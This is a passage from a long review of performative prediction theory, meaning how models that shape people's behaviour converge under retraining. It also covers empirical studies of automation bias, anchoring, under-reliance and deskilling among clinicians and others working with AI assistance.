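Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) is the average loss of model θ on the data that φ produces. The bracketed term is the effect of steering. In the coin example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one raises the first term from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the new estimates fit the radiologist's present behavior less well. Steering then lowers the risk by 0.0111, for a total of 0.1833.

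Retraining lowers only the first part. If the hospital deployed the optimal model, it would find that the radiologist was right on 76.7% of familiar scans, not the 83.3% the model estimated, and would treat the difference as a model error. Retraining would then move θ from 0.333 to 0.267, then to 0.253, and on back toward the stable value.

A model's stability is also much easier to check than its optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking stability takes only the data from one deployed model, whereas checking optimality means comparing every possible model, each on the data it would produce if deployed. Some methods look for the optimum by deploying slightly altered models and measuring how the loss changes. A hospital that used them would deliberately give its radiologist wrong estimates to find out how the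 radiologist responds.

The optimal model can also steer by underrating someone. Suppose the extra practice mainly tired the radiologist, so that ε was −0.2. The stable model would then correctly estimate 66.7% accuracy on familiar scans. The optimal model would estimate 64.3%, but the radiologist would be right on 67.1%.

Whether steering is welcome depends on the loss function, which the designer chooses. Perdomo (2025) mentions that a loss can reward a good outcome directly, for example by using −*y* in place of the squared error. In the coin example, such a loss would rank all the models equally, since overall accuracy never changes. A hospital that cares about missed diagnoses has to include them in the loss, because minimising prediction error alone does not favour good radiologists over predictable ones.

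### When retraining settles down

Retraining converged in the coin example because the radiologist responded weakly. The main theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues uses three quantities to specify how weak a response must be to guarantee convergence.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes, so two models whose parameters differ by a distance *d* produce data that differ by at most ε*d*. The theorem measures the difference between two sets of data by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the cases in one set must move to turn it into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum.

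If ε is smaller than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. To see why, compare what happens after the hospital deploys two models a distance *d* apart:

1. The two sets of data differ by at most ε*d*.
2. The slopes of the two average losses therefore differ by at most βε*d* at any point.
3. Because each loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, a difference in slope of βε*d* can separate the two minima by at most (εβ/γ)*d*.

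Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero wherever the models started. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 because only the outcomes respond to the model, so the factor is 0.2. The gap to the stable value shrinks fivefold each round, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

When the system acts on a single estimate and uses squared loss, the condition requires reliability to change by less than one point for each point of change in the estimate. The radiologist with *R*(*e*) = 0.95 − 0.10*e* meets it easily. The tiring radiologist under the gradual rule is exactly at the limit, because raising the estimate from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers their reliability from 0.90 to 0.80. This is why that hospital's estimate kept swinging by the same amount instead of settling.

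If the loss lacks curvature, retraining may never settle, even when outcomes respond only weakly to the model. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is β*y*θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome *y* equals εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it is lowest at one end of the range. Any positive θ leads to −1 at the next retraining, then to +1, and the two values alternate forever, however small ε is. An all-or-nothing decision about who reads the scans is similar, because a slight change in the data can reverse it completely.

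The theorem guarantees a stable model, which may not have the lowest loss. The distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when the response is weak.

### What the theorem requires of people

The designer controls β and γ by choosing the loss, but even these conditions can fail in practice. Farina and Perdomo point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses, lack the required curvature in models with several inputs unless the designer adds a penalty on large parameters. A heavier penalty raises γ and makes convergence easier to guarantee, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that it can also remove the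 stable models worth finding. With a heavy enough penalty, a hospital's model would give nearly the same estimate for every scan, and retraining would settle on that useless model.

The sensitivity condition concerns the people and the system's rules for using its estimates. It requires that similar models lead to similar behaviour, and it fails wherever a decision depends on a threshold, including the one built into deferral systems. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

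Without a threshold, people's behaviour might change smoothly, but the change would also have to be small. A small change is most doubtful where the estimate determines most of the practice a person gets, as it does for the radiologist who loses accuracy without regularly reading scans.

Nobody can know a person's ε in advance. A hospital could estimate it by changing the model slightly and measuring the radiologist again, but the theorem needs a limit that holds between every pair of models, including ones the hospital has never tried. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, see no clear way to verify such limits in practice. They recommend reading the guarantees as conditional statements that ordinary retraining is sensible if people respond weakly enough.

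### Strong and abrupt responses

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above the boundary of 1, finding a stable model is PPAD-complete in general. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient method. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data change linearly with the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters that affect one another. With a single estimate and a continuous response, a hospital could find a stable value by repeatedly halving the range that must contain it.

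Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the system choose at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. They prove that choosing at random among all the models that any such algorithm has produced gives a mixture as close to stable as one likes, given enough rounds. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond.

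One such algorithm uses the average of all measurements so far. The radiologist who tires easily scores 80% when the estimate is at least 0.85 and 90% otherwise. If the hospital starts with an estimate of 0.90 and then uses this algorithm, its estimates are 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.833, 0.85, 0.84. They approach 0.85 but keep alternating between the threshold and just below it, so the radiologist's workload swings as much as before, even though the estimates hardly change.

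Each deployment takes time, since the hospital must wait for enough readings before it can learn anything from the latest model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer deployments than earlier ones. Making the result ten times more precise adds a roughly fixed number of deployments, whereas earlier methods multiplied the number. The paper also shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the models in the mixture this method finds gives a single stable model. This averaging result doesn't apply to the tiring radiologist, whose response is too abrupt.

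### Calibrated but uninformative estimates

For systems that should give honest probabilities, the natural goal is calibration. Perdomo's 2025 result about randomised predictions guarantees more than a match on average. For each test *c* in a chosen collection, the predictor can satisfy

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \text{a small error}$$

where *p* is the estimate that the system acts on. The test *c*(*x*, *p*) is a weight that picks out certain scans or certain estimates, and the condition says that estimates and outcomes agree on average among the cases it picks out. If the only test gives every case equal weight, the condition requires just that the overall averages match, which is what the 1954 papers sought. More tests make the demand stricter.

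The proof relies on algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome. A radiologist who responds to an estimate can't disrupt calibration more than such an opponent could. The system runs the algorithm for *n* rounds, then picks one of its *n* past predictors at random for each later case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The proof assumes that predictions influence outcomes but not which cases arrive, so it does not directly cover a system that also changes the mix of scans.

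For the tiring radiologist, an even mixture of 0.85 and an estimate just below it is calibrated in this sense. The estimates are off by 5 points in opposite directions on heavy and light days, so the errors cancel in any test that gives nearly the same weight to nearly equal estimates. The guarantee for this kind of response covers only such tests. An auditor who rounded the estimates to whole percentages would find that the radiologist scored 85%, matching the estimate, but one who separated 0.8500 from 0.8499 would find scores of 80% and 90%.

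Perdomo's own example, adapted here to a radiologist, is more extreme. The radiologist's reliability is one percentage point above the estimate for estimates up to 50% and one point below it for higher ones. No single estimate matches the reliability it produces, but an even mixture of 50% and just over 50% passes all the same tests. The radiologist is then right about half the time, the estimates don't indicate when, and the average squared loss is 0.25, the worst that any estimate could produce. An estimate of 100% would have made the radiologist right 99% of the time, with a loss of 0.01.

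An estimate of 0% would also have had a loss of 0.01, because it would have made the radiologist wrong 99% of the time. The example therefore counts equally against calibration and low prediction error as goals. Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes enough of these tests is performatively stable under squared loss, and the example shows that a stable predictor can have the highest performative risk available.

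### Changes from outside the system

All these results assume that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add intrinsic drift. In their framework the data at time *t* are a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

*P*<sub>t</sub> stands for outcomes that the system does not influence, and α<sub>t</sub> is their share. A larger share makes it easier for retraining to keep up with the model's own effects, because the condition on ε relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest α<sub>t</sub> over the period. Suppose a radiologist's response alone would multiply every gap by 1.5 at each retraining, so that the estimate never settled. If half the outcomes are beyond the system's influence, the factor falls to 0.75 and the gaps shrink.

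But the stable model now moves as outside conditions change, and retraining has to follow it. Suppose that longer shifts lower μ in the coin example from 0.20 to 0.15. The stable value drops from 0.25 to about 0.19. The first retraining takes the model to 0.20, and the second takes it to about 0.19. One such change does little harm, but if conditions changed as much before every retraining, the model would always be fitted to conditions that no longer held. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the extra loss therefore grows with the total distance that the stable model moves.

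### People carry habits and skills forward

The distribution map has no memory. Deploying the same model in March and in September must produce the same data, whatever the hospital used in between. People are not like this, since a radiologist's reliability in September depends on what they practised over the summer. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj therefore replace the distribution map with a transition map,

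$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t)$$

in which the new data *d*<sub>t</sub> depend on the current model and on the previous data. For the radiologist, *d*<sub>t−1</sub> describes how reliable they were on each kind of scan last month. A stable outcome is now a pair, consisting of a model and a state of the radiologist, in which the model fits the state and the state no longer changes under the model.

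In one of their examples, people move part of the way towards their eventual response in each round:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\,\theta_t) = (1-\delta)\,d_{t-1} + \delta\,D(\theta_t)$$

Suppose the radiologist in the coin example moves a quarter of the way to their new reliability each month, so δ = 0.25. The hospital deploys the ordinary solution, θ = 0.20, which will eventually raise their reliability on familiar scans from 70% to 74%. After one month, their reliability is only 71%. If the hospital tested them then, it would find its estimate off by 1 point and might conclude that the system hardly affects people, although three quarters of the effect is still to come. If the hospital retrains every month, the gap to the stable value shrinks by a fifth each time, compared with four fifths without memory.

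Memory also makes convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) to be below 1, where ε now limits the response to both the model and the previous state. When β equals γ, ε must be below one half, rather than below 1 as in the original theorem. They give an example in which retraining diverges for any ε between one half and 1. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The radiologist who keeps three quarters of last month's habits has an ε of at least 0.75, which is too high to meet the condition, but retraining still converges in that case.

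A hospital could instead wait to retrain each model until the radiologist has finished adapting to it. Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules in a simulation based on credit records from 18,357 people, with three copies of the population adapting at different speeds. Retraining every round took less time, but waiting could take fewer retrainings. Accuracy reached a high level long before the models stopped changing, except when people responded very strongly, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that people have finished adapting.

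Their framework also assumes that, under any fixed model, people end up in the same state wherever they started. A radiologist who lost a skill under one model would therefore have to regain it fully after the hospital went back to the old one. The theorem guarantees a single stable pair, so it cannot cover Huang and Vishnoi's learners, who can end up at either of two extremes.

The Farina and Perdomo paper on online algorithms drops all such assumptions and lets the data in each round depend in any way on every model deployed so far, so the result covers lost skills, grudges and slow recoveries. No-regret algorithms still produce what the paper defines as a performatively stable sequence, in which the average loss of the deployed models is almost as low as that of the best single model on the same data.

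This guarantee only compares estimates on the same data. Suppose a system has acted for a year on an estimate of 0.75 for the radiologist who needs practice. No other fixed estimate would have fitted that year's readings better, so the sequence is stable. But if the system had acted on 0.90 from the start, the readings would have been different and there would have been fewer errors.

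## Automation bias and anchoring in AI-assisted judgment

The theorems about retraining take the radiologist's response to the system as given. Researchers study how people respond by showing them right and wrong AI answers and comparing how well they judge. Most of these experiments last a single session, so they measure the immediate effect of an AI answer, before people's skills and habits have had much time to change.

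### Two biases that often occur together

Automation bias, or following a machine instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. A radiologist makes an error of commission by calling a healthy woman back for more tests because the software marked a harmless spot, and an error of omission by overlooking a cancer because the software did not mark it. According to Sánchez's (2026) *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation.

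Anchoring is the pull of a first value or answer, whether from a machine or another source, on a later judgment. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration in 1974. They spun a rigged wheel in front of people and asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

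Anchoring and automation bias can each occur without the other. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis and then dismisses a correct AI suggestion is anchored to their first answer and relies too little on the AI. Someone who abandons a sound first answer because a machine disagrees shows automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then change their grades. Some had a good reason to change them, because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. Others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

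### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a grade for each scan, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

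Readers at every level of experience did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced readers were 79.7% accurate with correct suggestions and 19.8% accurate with wrong ones. The researchers compared only correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the 79.7% is not the readers' unaided accuracy. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping, and part from the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions being harder than the others.

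In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each reader read every scan once with a commercial AI product and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had wrongly marked a normal vessel, and the researchers recorded how often readers rated that spot as certainly not an aneurysm.

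| Readers | Dratsch and colleagues: correct grades, right suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: correct grades, wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: "certainly absent", no AI | Kim and colleagues: "certainly absent", false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

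The false marks swayed the inexperienced readers, who recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. But they also found every aneurysm with the AI, compared with 69% without it. The false marks did not sway the very experienced readers, even though they read 23% faster with the AI, so faster reading is not proof of less careful reading.

Very experienced readers may have resisted the aneurysm software because they could tell whether there was an aneurysm by inspecting the marked vessel, whereas neighbouring BI-RADS grades are harder to tell apart. The difference in method also matters, because nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the experts would have graded correctly without AI. The aneurysm study also had only three very experienced readers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

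Two of the nine readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. If a hospital recorded only their decisions, these follow-ups would look like deference to the AI, even though the readers' judgment of the scan had not changed.

Kim and colleagues measured bias only for false alarms. Many of their readers worried little about aneurysms the AI might miss, because they assumed the manufacturer had designed it to miss very few. Evidence from mammography suggests that this confidence is risky. In a study that Sánchez reviews, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers as they read 60 exams with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according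 to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, but the study is better evidence of harm than the larger drop in the Dratsch experiment, because it compares the same readers on the same cancers.

A reader can make an error after wrong advice without being biased. Suppose that an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reader is right on 80%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 69% of the time. If the reader has no other way to tell which AI answers are wrong, they will make the fewest errors by following all of them, even though they will then catch none of the AI's errors. The reader is biased only if they ignored, or did not look for, evidence that should have changed their mind. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had just seen ten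 correct suggestions and had little reason to expect that 30% of the rest would be wrong. Sánchez points out that this error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. But if a hospital relies on readers to catch AI errors, a low catch rate is a problem whether or not the readers are being reasonable.

### Separating the machine from the first answer

Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the plain images. Because the first answer readers saw came from a machine, either automation bias or anchoring could explain the shift in their judgments. Researchers can separate the two by varying the apparent source of the advice or when readers see it.

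Whether advice appears to come from an AI or a person seems to matter little. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) cites suggestive evidence of the same kind from laypeople. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to take advice.

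The effect of timing is harder to isolate. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which some saw an AI's opinion before giving their own and others gave theirs first. Both groups then received an AI-written comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The overall difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the group that saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

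Doctors are often advised to think before they consult an AI, and Sánchez suggests teaching them to do so. The trial does not support this advice, but it was a poor test because the AI alone scored 87%, so anything that weakened its influence was likely to lower the clinicians' scores. To test whether judging first protects people, researchers would need many cases in which the AI is wrong.

The order also changed what the AI wrote. Quantified Health (2025), a blog, explains that when clinicians went first, the AI received their diagnosis before producing its own analysis. Its final write-up then fully matched the clinician's initial diagnosis in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the clinician's diagnosis is wrong, the AI may therefore repeat the mistake in what appears to be a second opinion.

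People who answer a question before seeing an AI's response can still change their answer afterward. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians answered clinical questions, read GPT-4's responses and could then revise their answers. Their average score rose by about 0.7 points out of 4.

Two other experiments kept the information the same and changed only its order. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of a product's reviews influenced people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) found a similar effect without AI. People's estimates stayed closer to a number when they saw it before the background information. On average, those estimates were 51% as far from the number as the truth was, compared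 with 68% when people saw the number afterward. Both results suggest that an AI answer has more influence if it comes first, but neither experiment tested what happens when people commit to their own judgment before seeing the summary or number.

### Physicians with flawed chatbot advice

Radiology software usually marks a place that the reader can inspect, whereas a chatbot offers a whole diagnosis in fluent language. Sánchez observes that checking such a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it oneself.

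Qazi and colleagues tested how physicians handle flawed AI advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan, described in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician.

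Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, and the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of them. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss there was about 28 points.

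The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group. It also had no untrained group. The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but they might have done even worse without the training.

Some studies measure automation bias by counting how often people give the same wrong answer as the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does this for radiology residents. The count includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone, and agreement by chance is common. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, people's judgments already agreed with the AI's recommendation in 62.5% of observations before they received it.

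von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, avoid this problem by recording each person's answer before and after the advice. They count over-reliance only when someone gives up a correct answer for a wrong AI one. This measure has its own cost, because making people answer first changes the order of judgment and might change how they use the advice.

### Responding too little and working less

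Other research finds that people follow AI less than they should. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people online each judge 30 statements as true or false. Participants saw an AI's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They could also search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

Participants with AI assistance judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they added information that the AI lacked. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. In a second experiment, letting the AI alone decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%.

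The same participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a probability of 50%. Averaged over all statements, showing people the AI's estimate reduced their effort by only about a tenth.

It may seem odd that people lean on an AI enough to stop checking and yet do not follow it enough. Both can be true because effort and weight are different things. Effort affects how good a person's own evidence is, while weight is how far they let that evidence move them away from the AI's estimate. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let *L* be the strength of the person's evidence, meaning how many times more likely that evidence would be if the statement were true than if it were false. If the person's evidence is independent of the AI's, the correct odds that the statement is true are

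$$\frac{x}{1-x}\times L$$

Suppose an AI gives a claim an 80% probability of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. A careful search that pointed to "false" might multiply those odds by 1/9, making them 4 to 9, which would justify overruling the AI. But because the AI seems confident, the person only takes a quick look. This also points to "false", but it only multiplies the odds by 1/3, leaving them at 4 to 3 in favour of "true", so the person should follow the AI. If they give the quick look the weight of a careful search, they will wrongly answer "false", giving the AI too little weight even though it led them to search less.

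The data fit this account fairly well. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the under-response almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own evidence, and find that people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. For example, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Overconfidence was greatest among people who reported using no outside source. The reduced effort made participants' evidence only slightly less accurate. In an earlier study of medical diagnosis, Agarwal's team had instead attributed under-response to too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary between settings.

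Under-response also fits with the mammography results, because it describes all of a person's cases together, while the catch rate covers only the cases where the AI is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment graded about 20% of mammograms wrongly when the AI's suggestion was correct. Given their accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions, they would have graded 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. They followed the AI too often when it was wrong and too rarely when it was right. Telling them to trust it more, or less, would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. To reduce both, they would have to get better at recognizing which suggestions were wrong.

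According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. This may not be enough, because the fact-checkers saw calibrated probabilities and still combined them poorly with their own evidence.

Further evidence suggests that experts resist AI advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained people. In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on complex cases, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians may have gained so little from the model because they were anchored to their first diagnoses or because they wrote poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

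### From differences within a session to change over time

These experiments compare conditions, mostly within one session, and show that a person's reliability depends on the AI's output. Introducing an AI therefore causes one kind of performative drift, because it moves people from unaided to aided work. If the British screening readers performed in the clinic as they did in the experiment, their sensitivity on cancers that the AI misses would drop from 71% to 39% as soon as the hospital started using it. The old estimate of their sensitivity would be out of date, but a single new measurement would correct it. Reliability would keep changing after that only if the AI, the way it gives advice, or the person's habits also changed.

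A better AI can raise the accuracy of the people it assists even if their habits stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o, the model in their experiment, with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. They held people's accuracy at each stated probability fixed and found that the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly better than the AI alone. Such forecasts assume that people would treat the better system's answers the same way, which a single session with one system cannot establish.

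The advice can also change because the system acts on its estimate of the person. Suppose a hospital tests readers on cancers of a kind that the AI tends to miss, and shows AI prompts only to readers whose estimated sensitivity is below 80%. A reader who scores 71% starts to see the prompts and falls to 39%. The hospital therefore keeps the prompts on, and the reader scores 39% again. The estimate of 39% is self-fulfilling, since the reader would still score 71% without the prompts. This can happen without any gradual change in the reader's habits, so the single-session experiments are enough to make it plausible. No study has tested a system that works this way.

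Short experiments offer only limited evidence that habits change. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with an AI's help, and noticed that repeated advice could influence the answers people gave before they saw the next piece. That would be a change in people's own judgment, and it appeared within one session. Trust can also change quickly. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), trust fell during a short online study in which radiographers and students worked with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 exams.

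Agarwal and colleagues ran their two experiments about two months apart and found no significant difference in how accuracy depended on the AI's stated probability. But the second experiment used new participants, so this result is little evidence of how one person changes over months of working with the same system. In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj's model, people move only part of the way to their eventual response in each round, so a single session measures the first step. Loss of skill and growing trust could make the later steps larger or change their direction.

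## How skill, trust and vigilance change with continued use

A radiologist who has worked with an AI for a year may read scans less well without it than they did before. They may also expect more or less of the AI than they did at first, and may be used to a different mix of scans. Any of these changes can make an earlier estimate of their reliability outdated. The changes happen at different speeds, and the evidence for each depends heavily on what researchers compare.

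### Unaided detection after AI arrives

Deskilling is a loss of unaided accuracy after a period of working with assistance. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate, a standard measure of a doctor's performance, is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

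*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided examinations from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

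The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas as well as on how reliably endoscopists find them. The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked without AI over the same months, so a change in the patients could have caused some or all of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people.

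A change in the mix of patients could explain the whole drop in adenoma detection only if the share of patients with adenomas had fallen by about a fifth. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. But they adjusted for age using only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

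Regression to the mean is another possible explanation. A centre that does unusually well in one period will probably do less well in the next, and the two centres with the highest initial rates did fall the most. However, rates fell at all four centres, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone unless the earlier months were unusually good everywhere. Much of the drop also came from the five women among the endoscopists, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the fourteen men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

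On days when the AI was on, the detection rate was 25.3%. This was 2.9 points higher than in unaided examinations from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations from before the AI arrived. The second difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy, because doctors in the unaided arm were often using AI for their other patients. Similarly, a hospital's measurements of unaided accuracy on AI-free days may not show how its doctors performed before they had AI.

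### A trial that removed the AI again

A Norwegian trial found no lasting change. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

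| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced group's improvement while using the AI. They seem to have kept part of that gain afterwards, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and those three had some of the lower detection rates. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp in that phase were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03).

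Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI's marks might search less carefully on AI-free days, then recover once they stop using AI altogether. If so, both results could be right. The studies also used different measures. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the losses may have been mostly among smaller growths, many of which the Norwegian measure excludes.

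The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss of skill. It had no comparison group either, and for the inexperienced doctors an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval (odds ratio 0.76 to 1.12) includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

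In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and it improved faster among those who were already good at it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues have the same worry about this study, that over three years doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

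Even if the Polish drop is real, the doctors may not have become worse overall. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise spotting polyps less and focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else, and the Polish researchers' reply to the letter describes the study as hypothesis-generating.

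### Learning a new skill with AI help

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence about cause, but most of them study people who are still learning. A low score in these experiments means that someone learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

In a trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers did a task that required learning a new programming library, with or without AI. Those with AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a later test without it. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) both discuss this trial. The second paper also reviews a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved people's work while they had it but lowered their unaided performance afterwards by about 0.42 standard deviations.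 The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

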